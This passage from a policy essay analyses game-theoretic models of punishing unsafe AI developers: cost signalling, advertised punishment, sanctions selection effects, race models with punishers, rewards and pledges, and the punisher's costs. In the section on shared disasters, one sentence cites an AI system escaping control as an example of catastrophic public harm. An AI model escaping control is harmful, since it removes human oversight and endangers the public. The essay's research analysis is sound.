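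Quek tested the four kinds of cost separately on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. They read about a country that threatens war unless another country withdraws from disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost at one of three levels, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), and then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The table gives the average ratings.

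| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat more credible than no cost for every kind of cost except instalment costs, where the difference could be due to chance. A low cost helped only if it was reducible. This suggests that a token sacrifice is often no better than none, so a state that publicly punishes a developer it hardly trades with may not make its threats more credible.

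Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row. At a cost of 0, all four descriptions amount to the same threat, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost (0.85) or a high tied-hands cost (0.46), so the wording must have influenced people a good deal.

The participants also had nothing at stake in whether they judged the threat correctly. In earlier experiments Quek published in 2016, participants played signalling games with real incentives. Senders were more likely to sink costs when they had high resolve, as the theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to give in whether or not the sender had sunk a cost. Even a threat that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

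Leaders might read signals differently from the public. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals influenced their assessments of resolve. Members with different outlooks on foreign policy varied considerably in how credible they found a signal, and military or political experience did not explain the differences. The historical evidence is weaker. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

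An expensive public punishment would therefore probably make many bystanders think the punisher is more resolute. It is less clear that they would act on that belief, and Quek's 2016 result is a reason to doubt it.

### A model of advertised punishment

Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, model what happens when punishers pay to make their punishments known. Pairs of players face the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the table in the first section (1 each for keeping the norm, 0 each for breaching it, and 2 against −1 for a lone breach). Four strategies compete:

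- *Advertising punishers* keep the norm, punish anyone who breaches it against them, and pay to tell later opponents about it.
- *Deaf defectors* always breach.
- *Heeding defectors* breach too, except against a punisher whose notice they have received.
- *Plain cooperators* always keep the norm and never punish.

(Cimpeanu and Han label these PT, D, DT and C.) Punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by k = 1 and the target's by F = 3, and advertising reduces the punisher's payoff by another a = 1. We leave out the plain cooperators for now. In a very large population, let x be the share of punishers, d the share of deaf defectors and h the share of heeding defectors. The average payoffs follow.

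| Strategy | Average payoff | With F = 3, k = 1, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising punisher | (1 − d) + d(−1 − k − a) | 1 − 4d |
| Deaf defector | x(2 − F) | −x |
| Heeding defector | x | x |

A punisher gets 1 from everyone except deaf defectors. Against a deaf defector, it loses 1 from the breach, 1 from punishing and 1 from advertising. The deaf defector gains 2 from the breach but loses 3 to the penalty, for a net loss of 1. A heeding defector keeps the norm with the punisher and gets 1. Defectors get nothing from one another.

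A defector who heeds the notice therefore does better than one who ignores it by x − (−x) = 2x. If half the population are punishers, the first gets 0.5 on average and the second loses 0.5. In general the advantage is x(F − 1), so heeding is better whenever the penalty F exceeds 1, as in the first section. The advantage is proportional to the share of punishers. When they make up 5% of the population it is only 0.1, so defectors who ignore the notice have little reason to change.

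Strategies spread by imitation. In the version with a very large population, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. If 50% of the population are punishers, 10% deaf defectors and 40% heeding defectors, punishers get 0.6, heeding defectors 0.5 and deaf defectors −0.5, with an average of 0.45. Punishers and heeding defectors both become more common, while deaf defectors die out. Once they are gone, punishers get 1. Heeding defectors breach against each other, so they get only x, the punishers' share of the population, and punishers take over.

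Punishers do not always reach that point. They do better than heeding defectors only if 1 − 4d > x, which is equivalent to h > 3d, so heeding defectors must outnumber deaf ones by more than three to one. The same condition determines whether a few punishers can establish themselves among defectors, so they can do so only if less than a quarter of the defectors are deaf.

Cimpeanu and Han compare punishers with deaf defectors, who ignore advertising, both when the punishers advertise and when they don't. The two strategies do equally well when punishers make up 1/2 of the population without advertising, or 3/5 with it. Cimpeanu and Han read the higher figure as a slight advantage for advertising punishers, but their own payoffs imply the opposite. Punishers spread when their share is above this threshold and die out when it is below, and advertising raises the threshold because it lowers their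 payoff without deterring deaf defectors. At 55% punishers, for instance, a deaf defector gets −0.55. A punisher that doesn't advertise gets 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35 and spreads, while one that advertises gets 1 − 4 × 0.45 = −0.8 and declines.

The benefit comes entirely from defectors who heed the notice. Suppose 20% of the population are punishers and the rest are defectors. If all the defectors ignore the notice, a punisher's payoff is −2.2. If 70% of the population heed it and 10% ignore it, a punisher's payoff is 0.6, which is higher than that of either kind of defector.

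In a version with 100 players, 60 punishers and 40 heeding defectors, a punisher can recover the loss from a single punishment. Each punisher punishes the first defector it meets, and the other 39 then keep the norm with it. That first encounter leaves the punisher with −3 instead of 1, a loss of 4, or about 0.04 for each of its 99 encounters. If the 40 defectors were deaf, the punisher would lose 4 in each of 40 encounters, or about 1.6 per encounter averaged over all 99.

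Heeding defectors also help with second-order free riding, which means keeping the norm while leaving others to punish breaches. Without advertising, plain cooperators do better than punishers whenever there are any defectors, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. With advertising, heeding defectors keep the norm with punishers but still exploit plain cooperators. Punishers' payoff then exceeds plain cooperators' by 2(h − d), so punishers do better if heeding defectors (h) outnumber deaf ones (d).

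### The simulations

Cimpeanu and Han then simulated all four strategies. In each generation, each of 100 agents played every other agent, and an agent could copy the strategy of a more successful one or, rarely, switch strategy at random. They ran each simulation for 10,000 generations, averaged the results over the last 1,000, and repeated this 500 times for each setting.

When advertising reduced an agent's payoff by only 0.01, close to 50% of agents cooperated, even when punishers lost more than their targets. About 70% cooperated once targets lost more than 1.5 times as much as punishers. In simulations without advertising, punishment raised cooperation only when targets lost more than about three times as much as punishers. These percentages count punishers and plain cooperators but leave out heeding defectors, who also keep the norm some of the time.

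When punishing or advertising greatly reduced a player's payoff, some runs cycled. Defectors who heeded the threat of punishment took over, which let punishers flourish, and defection then rose again. An average of 50% can therefore hide large swings, and a safety regime that collapsed every few years would be poor even if its average looked respectable.

Advertising generally left the population better off too. When the penalty was large relative to the cost of punishing, the average payoff was about −25 without advertising and about 75 with it, compared with 99 under full cooperation. But in the simulations with advertising, payoffs fell sharply if punishing cost more than 2. They also fell when advertising was expensive, even as cooperation rose, because the population spent so much on it. Where punishment was already effective, costly advertising could leave the population worse off.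 A regulator that can only impose modest fines may therefore gain more from publicising them than one whose penalties are already severe.

### What the model assumes

The heeding defectors assume that a player who has punished once will punish again, and the rules of the model make this true. The difficulty in the previous section's reputation models was whether observers should believe it, and Cimpeanu and Han show what happens if they do.

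In the model, only those who have carried out a punishment can advertise it. Real punishers can bluff, for example by announcing a large fine and then quietly suspending most of it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists the ease of faking signals among the main problems with using them to encourage good conduct in AI. Suppose a share f of those who advertise would never actually punish. Ignoring a notice then yields 2 − 3(1 − f) on average, while heeding it yields 1, so heeding pays as long as fewer than two-thirds are bluffing. If the penalty is 1.5 instead of 3, the limit falls to one-third. A few bluffers would do little harm, but they keep the payoff that real punishers give up, so bluffing would spread in a population that copies successful strategies.

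The notices in the model are also unambiguous, but CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences. In AI, the most damaging confusion may be over what the target did wrong. When a punisher penalises a developer that reported its own accident, it may mean to condemn the carelessness, but other developers may learn to keep quiet. If this halves the chance of detecting a breach from 50% to 25%, the penalty needed for deterrence doubles from 2 to 4. A punisher can reduce the problem by stating exactly which conduct it is punishing and by visibly showing more leniency to those who report their own breaches.

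Everyone in the model has the same power and the same temptations, but a leading laboratory that stood to gain 5 from an early release would ignore notice of a penalty of 3. The condition for punishers to spread matters less for a dominant punisher, which does not need others to copy it. The share of developers who heed its punishments still matters. Few developers of advanced AI are likely to miss a major penalty, so those who ignore it would mostly be those who think they are too powerful, too useful or too far away to be punished next.

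The model also leaves out retaliation. If each deaf defector retaliated, reducing the punisher's payoff by 3 and losing nothing itself, the punisher's payoff would fall from 1 − 4d to 1 − 7d. A few punishers could then establish themselves only if less than one-seventh of defectors were deaf, instead of one-quarter. In a population with only punishers and deaf defectors, the threshold would rise from 3/5 to 3/4. Advertising might also make retaliation more likely, because everyone would know who was responsible and the target would find it harder not to respond.

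### Why successful threats leave little trace

In the example with 60 punishers and 40 heeding defectors, each punisher deters 39 breaches and punishes one. An observer who counted only punishments would miss the 39 that were deterred. Studies of economic sanctions have the same problem, which they call selection.

Suppose a coalition of states threatens 100 developers with penalties. Fifty comply at once. The coalition penalises the other fifty, and fifteen of those then comply. The penalties worked in 30% of the cases where the coalition imposed them, but the policy as a whole worked in 65 of the 100 cases. Neither figure includes developers who never considered a breach because they expected a penalty.

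Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that most successful coercion should end with sanctions threatened but not imposed, because a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they start. Sanctions therefore fall disproportionately on targets that won't concede to them.

*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) describes a model that Morgan developed with Anne Miers in 1999. In the model, some targets are weak and would comply if sanctioned, while others are tough and never would. Tough targets always resist threats. Weak ones sometimes resist too, hoping the sender will take them for tough and back down, so the sender must sometimes impose sanctions to keep its threats credible. Even under the best conditions, imposed sanctions in this model succeed at most half the time, so Morgan and Kobayashi are not surprised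 that the real figure is around 30%.

But when Morgan and Kobayashi tested the model's more specific predictions, the data did not support them. The model predicts, for example, that threats succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sender little, and that senders are less willing to follow through when sanctions would cost the target a lot, because a target that holds out despite those costs is probably tough. Senders and targets seemed to take little account of each other in these ways. Morgan and Kobayashi still find that sanctions frequently work at the threat stage, so selection seems real even if this explanation for it is wrong. They suspect that legal enforcement and the adjustments of individual firms matter more than bargaining between governments. If something similar is true of AI, penalties might deter mainly because company lawyers treat them as part of the cost of a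 release, without anyone trying to judge the government's resolve.

Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, found that threats succeed more often when the sanctions would cost the target more. Compared with imposed sanctions, threats did especially well when the two countries had close diplomatic ties, which presumably left less doubt about what the sender would do, and when the sender was a democracy, whose leaders are thought to face higher audience costs. One of their examples meets all these conditions, so it is hard to tell which of them made the threat succeed. In 1991 the United States threatened to cancel a $10 billion loan to Israel unless it froze settlement construction, and Israel gave way.

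A threat remains believable only if the punisher carries it out often enough. Walentek and colleagues cite Timothy Peterson's finding that targets are more willing to accommodate those with a strong record of carrying out their threats. A private concession adds nothing to that record, so a punisher may have to publicise some of its successes, even though targets find it easier to give way quietly.

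The selection problem also makes it easy to overstate how much threats deter. If no developer releases an untested model for two years, the government's threats may have worked, or perhaps nobody wanted to release one. Better evidence would be a developer postponing a launch soon after the threat, or internal messages that weigh the penalty against the gain. If developers beyond the government's reach cut back on testing while those within reach did not, the threat probably made a difference.

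## Slowing down an unsafe rival during a race

In the models so far, a breach brought a fixed gain, and the punisher deterred it by threatening a larger loss. A developer that skips safety work to win a race may be after a prize much larger than any fine. A punisher might then do better to take away the speed the developer gains by skipping that work, for example by refusing to share research, cutting off chips, or reporting the developer to the authorities.

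A group led by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, has studied this in a series of papers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes the race that the later papers build on.

### The race and its three regions

Two developers each need to complete W steps to dominate a field of AI. Each round, a safe developer pays a small cost c and completes one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a large prize B, which they split if they finish together. The two also share a modest market income b each round, in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer may lose all its gains in a disaster. "Risk" below means the chance of such a disaster for a developer that is unsafe in every round. One that is unsafe half the time faces half that chance.

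This example uses W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, values taken from Han and colleagues. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize, so each averages 50 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes alone after about 67 rounds. If no disaster occurs, it averages 150 per round, and two unsafe developers racing each other average 75 each. Market income and the safety cost change these figures by only a few units, so the table leaves them out.

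| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer gets | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer gets | 150 × (1 − risk) | 75 × (1 − risk) |

Each developer gets 50 if everyone is safe and 75 × (1 − risk) if everyone is unsafe, so developers as a group are better off safe when the risk is above 0.33. More generally, for an unsafe speed s, they are better off safe when the risk is above 1 − 1/s.

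A separate condition determines which behaviour spreads. Developers in the model copy those who do better, and in a large population safety tends to spread if it does better on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Game theorists call this risk dominance. Here it requires 50 + 0 > (150 + 75) × (1 − risk), which holds when the risk is above 0.78. The general condition is risk > 1 − 1/(3s).

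Above the upper threshold of 0.78, safe work is better for the group and competition selects it. Below the lower threshold of 0.33, the same is true of unsafe work. Between the two, the group would be better off if developers worked safely, but competition selects unsafe work. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that a regulator should intervene only there.

At a risk of 0.6, for instance, an unsafe developer gets 60 against a safe rival and 30 against an unsafe one, compared with 50 and 0 for a safe developer, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. At a risk of 0.7, the unsafe payoffs fall to 45 and 22.5, so a developer does best to match its rival. Unsafe work still tends to spread, because a safe developer loses the whole prize to an unsafe rival. Even at a risk of 0.9, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones gets nothing, so safety may fail to take hold in a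 small industry that starts out unsafe, regardless of what the formula predicts for a large population.

The dilemma zone grows with the number of competitors. With five teams in each race, its upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because it becomes more likely that at least one team is unsafe and wins. The lower limit stays at 0.33.

Han and colleagues also tried tit for tat, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. This strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it doesn't help in a short race. After one safe round against an unsafe rival, the developer is half a step behind. Both then move at the same speed, so the developer never catches up, and it loses the entire prize. This outcome is unrealistically harsh, since real developers often recover from much longer delays.

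Fines on current income also make no difference in a short race. If an unsafe developer loses a round's income whenever it is caught, it loses at most 4, while the prize is worth far more per round. In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds only about 0.01 per round, so income matters more. If unsafe work is detected in 60% of those rounds, safe development prevails at any level of risk, even though developers as a group would earn more by being unsafe when the risk is below 0.22. A regulator that relies on monitoring and modest fines may therefore be too strict in a long race and have no effect in a short one.

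### A punisher that slows both sides

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a punisher to the short race. The punisher always acts safely. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, the punisher reduces the rival's speed for the rest of the race, and its own speed falls too.

Suppose both sides slow down by the same amount, a. The unsafe rival completes s steps in the first round and s − a in each later one, so it finishes after r rounds, where

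r = (W − a)/(s − a).

It still wins, because the punisher is even slower. But it now averages only (1 − risk) × B/r per round. Punishers tend to displace unsafe developers if they do better against a rival that is equally likely to be either type. Leaving out the small terms, this requires

B/(2W) > (1 − risk) × (sB/(2W) + B/r).

The left side is a punisher's share when it meets another punisher. It gets nothing from the prize against an unsafe rival. On the right are an unsafe developer's winnings against its own kind and against a punisher. Multiplying through by 2W/B and rearranging gives

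risk > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

The longer the punishment prolongs the race, the larger r becomes and the lower the risk at which punishers prevail. Han and colleagues write that the condition is easier to meet when r is small, but the formula implies the opposite, as does their advice to slow the rival as much as possible. The table shows the results for s = 1.5 and W = 100.

| Slowdown for each side | Punisher's speed | Unsafe rival's speed | Rounds until the rival wins | Punishers prevail if risk exceeds |
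|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 264 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | never | 0.33 |

At a slowdown of 1.125, the threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.56, but the punisher's own speed becomes slightly negative. In the model, this means that punishing destroys some of the work it has done. At a slowdown of 1.5, nobody finishes the race and the dilemma zone disappears.

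Han and colleagues conclude that strong punishment can make developers safer even when it is inefficient, meaning that it slows the punisher as much as the target. They contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, in which punishment helps only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because they measure efficiency in speed rather than payoff. A safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so slowing down costs it only some market income. At a slowdown of 1.125 and a risk of 0.6, punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by 1.6 per round and the target's by about 44, which makes it extremely efficient in terms of payoff. A punisher that still had a good chance of winning would lose much more by slowing down.

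The result also depends on counting payoffs per round. The rival in the fourth row still wins the whole prize, but takes four times as long, so the prize counts for about a quarter as much. Counting payoffs this way makes sense for a product whose value lies in early sales. If a developer or a state cares only about being first, however long that takes, no equal slowdown short of a complete stop would deter it.

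Even where punishers become dominant, they don't stay dominant. Once everyone is safe, there is nobody to punish, so punishers and safe developers that never punish do equally well, and the number of punishers can fall by chance. Unsafe developers then spread among the non-punishers until punishers displace the unsafe developers again.

### Punishment that works too well

If the punisher slows its rival by 1 and itself by only 0.3, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher then wins after about 142 rounds and averages 70 per round. At a risk of only 0.1, an unsafe developer would get 67.5 against another unsafe developer and almost nothing against a punisher. Punishing is better against either opponent, so punishers take over.

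But at that risk the developers were better off being unsafe, so everyone now gets 50 instead of 67.5. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and it arises because the punisher wins the race by holding its rival back. A dominant actor that can slow others at little loss to itself is in the same position, so its punishments may be most effective when there is least reason to punish.

This is hard to avoid without knowing the risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. Without punishment, everyone is unsafe and gets 67.5 in the first case and 30 in the second, an average of 48.75. With efficient punishment, everyone gets 50 in both cases, which is barely better. Punishing only when the risk is 0.6 would raise the average to 58.75, but the punisher would have to know the risk. For a new technology, the punisher may not find that out until many people are already using it.

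Han and colleagues therefore compare punishment with rewards. A rewarder is always safe and speeds up other safe developers, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, though this slows it down. If a reward speeds up the recipient by g and slows the giver by a, rewarders tend to displace unsafe developers when

risk > 1 − (1 + g − a)/(3s).

With g = 3 and a = 1.5, the threshold is 0.44. If g and a are equal, it stays at 0.78, so a reward, unlike punishment, lowers the threshold only if it helps the recipient more than it hurts the giver. Sharing research might do this, since the giver keeps what it shares, but lending staff or computing power usually wouldn't.

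Rewards don't suppress useful risk-taking when the risk is low, because developers that give them remain rare. Safe developers that accept rewards but give none, the free riders, always do better than those that give them. Rewarders displace some unsafe developers, free riders then displace the rewarders, and at low risk unsafe developers displace the free riders. In the dilemma zone, punishment generally reduces unsafe work at least as much as rewards do, except when rewards slow the giver a good deal but help the recipient much more. If both punishers and rewarders are present, the punishers win out, because they too accept rewards without giving any.

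Han and colleagues recommend rewards while the risk is unclear, and strong sanctions where people know early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft and medical products. This seems sensible, but rewards funded only by other developers are unlikely to last. A government could fund them instead, for instance by giving free computing time to laboratories that pass an audit.

### Penalties only for those who made a pledge

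Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only developers that promised to be safe. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let developers decide before the race whether to pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. There are five strategies:

- *Punishing pledgers* keep a pledge and punish anyone who breaks one made with them.
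- *Non-punishing pledgers* keep a pledge but leave punishment to others.
- *Cheats* make the pledge and are unsafe anyway.
- *Open risk-takers* refuse to pledge and are unsafe.
- *Independent safe developers* refuse to pledge but are always safe.

Nobody punishes an open risk-taker, but both kinds of pledger act unsafely when their rival refuses to pledge, and this provides much of the deterrent. At a risk of 0.6, two pledgers get 50 each, while a pledger and an open risk-taker get 30 each, so refusing to pledge gains nothing. If pledging is free, punishing pledgers do better than open risk-takers whenever 50 > 75 × (1 − risk), which is when the risk is above 0.33. The group is also better off being safe above that level. Tit for tat failed because players could lose the race by being safe for one round too many, and knowing a rival's intentions in advance prevents this.

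The penalty is needed because of the cheats. At a risk of 0.6, a cheat would get a payoff of 60 against a sincere pledger if nobody punished it, but about 20 if the punisher slowed both sides by 1.

In the simulations, open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, pledgers who punish dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent safe developers dominate at higher risk. Some cheats survive when punishment is inefficient. Results are similar if an outside body such as the European Union punishes broken pledges, although a weaker penalty reduces unsafe work less in the dilemma zone. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, finds that punishing all unsafe work reduces it in the dilemma zone but also suppresses it at low risk, while punishing only broken pledges avoids that side effect.

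The model offers some support for treating open refusal more leniently than a broken promise. It also addresses the worry that penalties for broken promises will discourage developers from making them, since a developer that refuses to pledge loses its rivals' restraint. But this works only if safe developers are willing to drop their own safeguards. In a race with many participants, a single refusal might lead all the others to drop theirs. A laboratory that believed unsafe work was dangerous would find this an odd way to enforce safety, and its rivals might doubt that it would abandon its safeguards.

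### When developers differ in influence

In these models, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about a thousand developers on a network. Each developer races against its neighbours, adds up its winnings, and may copy a neighbour that does better.

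Little changes on a grid where every developer has four neighbours, but unsafe work becomes much less common on a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few. The dilemma zone shrinks there but does not disappear. This is probably because neighbours copy a successful hub. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe hub gets 60 from each safe neighbour but only 30 from each neighbour that has copied it, while a safe hub gets 50 from each neighbour that copies it.

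Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected developers permanently safe. In the dilemma zone of the short race, a few of them greatly reduced unsafe work among the rest. Where the risk was low, useful risk-taking declined more gradually. In the long race, making only the best-connected developer permanently safe usually made the whole population safe, even when this was bad for the group.

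This suggests that a regulator could concentrate on a few leading developers. But the influential developers in this model are hubs, meaning those with many links, and they matter because they collect winnings from many races at once. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's winnings by its number of links, the results were almost the same as without a network. Hubs are also no faster than other developers and cannot slow them down. The model is therefore better evidence about leading by example than about punishment by a dominant actor.

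### How a slowed rival might respond

Recent experiments have put people and language models into similar races. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The race has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The larger the share of a company's rounds that were unsafe, the higher its own risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it earned. Frontier language models tended to adopt more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human decision-makers.

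*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a rival's unsafe choice in one round made human players much more likely to choose unsafe development in the next. Players who fell behind also chose it more often. The level of risk mattered less. Unsafe choices were somewhat rarer at higher risk, but the difference was not statistically significant.

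Slowing an unsafe rival puts it behind in the race. If developers cut more corners when they fall behind, a partial slowdown could make the target more dangerous for as long as it still hoped to catch up. Han's punishment model doesn't capture this risk, because an unsafe developer in the model never changes its behaviour during a race, and punishment works by making others less likely to copy it. A punisher could reduce the risk by promising to restore the target's access as soon as it resumes its safety work, an option the model doesn't include.

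The target may also retaliate. The efficient punisher described above wins by moving at a speed of 0.7 against the unsafe developer's 0.5. If the target could slow the punisher by a further 0.3 without losing speed itself, the punisher would fall to 0.4 and the unsafe developer would win. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the punishment paper, acknowledges that an honest safety mistake might intensify a race and set off long-term retaliation. It leaves this to future work, along with developers of unequal speed and levels of safety between full and none.

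### If the disaster harms everyone

The model's most serious limitation is its assumption that disaster falls mainly on the unsafe developer. When Han and colleagues call an outcome better for society, they mean that the average developer earns more. They justify this by arguing that AI risk is directed more at individual developers or users than at everyone. That may be true of a failed product, but it would not be true of an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped control.

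Their 2019 paper includes a version in which a disaster also wipes out some or all of the safe rival's earnings, and in a short race the three regions stay the same. This offers limited reassurance, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster.

Suppose instead that a disaster also harms the public by k times the value of the prize. Two unsafe developers then produce 150 × (1 − risk − k × risk) per round for society, compared with 100 for two safe ones. Safety is better for society when the risk exceeds (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k). If the harm is ten times the prize, this threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.03. The upper limit of the dilemma zone stays at 0.78 because the developers do not bear this public harm.

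The region in which unsafe work benefits society then almost disappears, which removes most of the concern about over-regulation. This strengthens the case for punishment but weakens the case for limiting it to broken pledges. If each race had a one-in-ten chance of causing enormous harm, developers in the pledge model would still openly refuse to pledge, and nobody would stop them.

Developers have some reason to be careful if a disaster would hurt them too. Suppose a disaster would make every developer, safe or not, lose an amount equal to the prize. Competition would then select safety when the risk exceeds 0.47, instead of 0.78. But a developer facing an unsafe rival would still do better by being unsafe too, because in this version its own caution can't prevent the disaster and would also make it lose the race.

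The risk of a shared disaster also gives a punisher a direct reason to act, even if it has no bystanders to impress. But slowing the rival may not be enough. In Han's model, the chance of disaster depends on the share of rounds that were unsafe, so a developer that takes 264 rounds to finish is just as dangerous as one that takes 67. The delay helps only if someone uses the time to make the technology safer or to persuade the developer to change course.

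Several models from 2026 assume that a disaster would affect every competitor. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and a moratorium. A state that wins while racing avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.85, and one that wins while observing the moratorium always avoids it. After a safe outcome, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − A, where A is the winner's advantage. Suppose that the states are evenly matched and that a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both observe the moratorium, each expects 1 − A/2. A state that races alone gets 0.85 on average if it wins and 1 − A if it loses. Losing is always worse than 1 − A/2, so racing alone can benefit a state only if 0.85 is more than 1 − A/2, which requires A to be above 0.3. If A is lower, neither state gains by breaking the moratorium, so punishment isn't needed. If A is 1, a state gains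 by racing alone once doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 59%.

The size of the winner's advantage matters a great deal, but most earlier models assume that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises this assumption and points to arrangements that would shrink the advantage, such as shared safety testing and a Windfall Clause, under which companies would distribute extraordinary AI profits more widely. A smaller advantage might deter some breaches that no credible penalty could.

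*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. In what the paper calls pacing, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. According to the summary of these results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

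If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, the leading firm most needs to slow down, and slowing a firm that is behind does little for safety. A dominant actor in AI is likely to be that leading firm or its home government. It may find punishing a rival much easier than pausing, and even if it did pause, rivals that can't see what it is building couldn't tell.

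## What punishment costs the punisher

The examples so far have mostly treated the punisher's loss as a single number, such as the 10 units one state lost by punishing a breach. In practice the loss has several sources, and the easiest to measure may not be the largest.

### Five kinds of cost

A government that cuts off a foreign developer needs investigators to establish the breach, lawyers to defend the decision and customs officers to enforce it. Its companies lose a customer, a supplier or both, and its citizens may lose access to the developer's models. These losses in resources and trade begin at once, and accountants can quantify them.

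The target may also retaliate, for example by taxing the punisher's exports or withholding a material the punisher needs. The punisher can only guess beforehand how much damage this will do, because the target chooses the method and will look for the most harmful one.

Punishing can slow the punisher's own AI development, as it did in the race model. Chip companies fund research partly from foreign sales, which a penalty may reduce, and laboratories may lose foreign staff and collaborators. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that if the United States accepts new limits on its AI industry, other nations will use them to catch up or pull ahead. Their worry about treaties also applies to any penalty that slows the punisher's own developers. It applies less if the penalty slows the target more than the punisher, since the punisher's lead depends on their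 relative progress.

Punishment can also reduce the punisher's future leverage. A threat to cut off chips works only while the target needs the chips. Carrying out the threat gives the target a strong reason to make its own chips or find another seller, and if it succeeds, the punisher can't use the threat again. In January 1980 President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union bought more from Argentina and other sellers, and President Reagan lifted the embargo the following year.

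Two states that quarrel over a penalty may also stop cooperating on other matters, such as warning each other about accidents. If the target stops reporting its accidents, the punisher could be less safe than before the penalty.

The earlier break-even calculation can include all five. Punishing pays, from the punisher's point of view, if

D + n × h × Δ > C.

Here D is the harm from the original breach that the punishment undoes, n is the number of later occasions when someone might commit a breach, h is the harm each breach would do to the punisher, Δ is how much the punishment lowers the chance of a breach on each occasion, and C is the sum of the five costs.

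The next table uses invented numbers for a state that is considering whether to cut a foreign developer off from its chips for two years after an unsafe release.

| Cost | How it arises | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and lost trade | 3 a year for two years | 6 |
| Retaliation | 40% chance of losing 10 | 4 |
| Lost progress in the race | Chip makers spend less on research | 2 |
| Lost leverage | 25% chance that the target finds a lasting substitute, at a loss of 12 | 3 |
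| Lost cooperation | 10% chance of losing an inspection agreement worth 10 | 1 |
| Total | | 16 |

Suppose the cutoff undoes 3 units of harm. Other developers will have twelve opportunities to commit a similar breach, each breach would do the state 10 units of harm, and the punishment makes each breach 10 percentage points less likely. The benefit is 3 + 12 × 10 × 0.1 = 15 units, so the state loses 1 unit by punishing.

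If the state had counted only resources and lost trade, it would have expected to gain 9 and would have thought that lowering the chance of each breach by 2.5 percentage points was enough, when it needs almost 11. The result also depends on guesses. If the chance of retaliation is 20% instead of 40%, the state expects to gain 1 instead of losing 1.

### Who pays when everyone benefits

Other states also benefit from deterrence. Suppose the state in the example suffers half of all the harm that breaches cause. Its punishment is then worth 30 to the world and costs 16. The state bears the whole cost but receives only 15 of the benefit, so it loses 1, while the others gain 15 between them and bear none of the cost. This is the second-order free riding discussed earlier in connection with advertised punishment, and it can undermine even a norm that everybody keeps.

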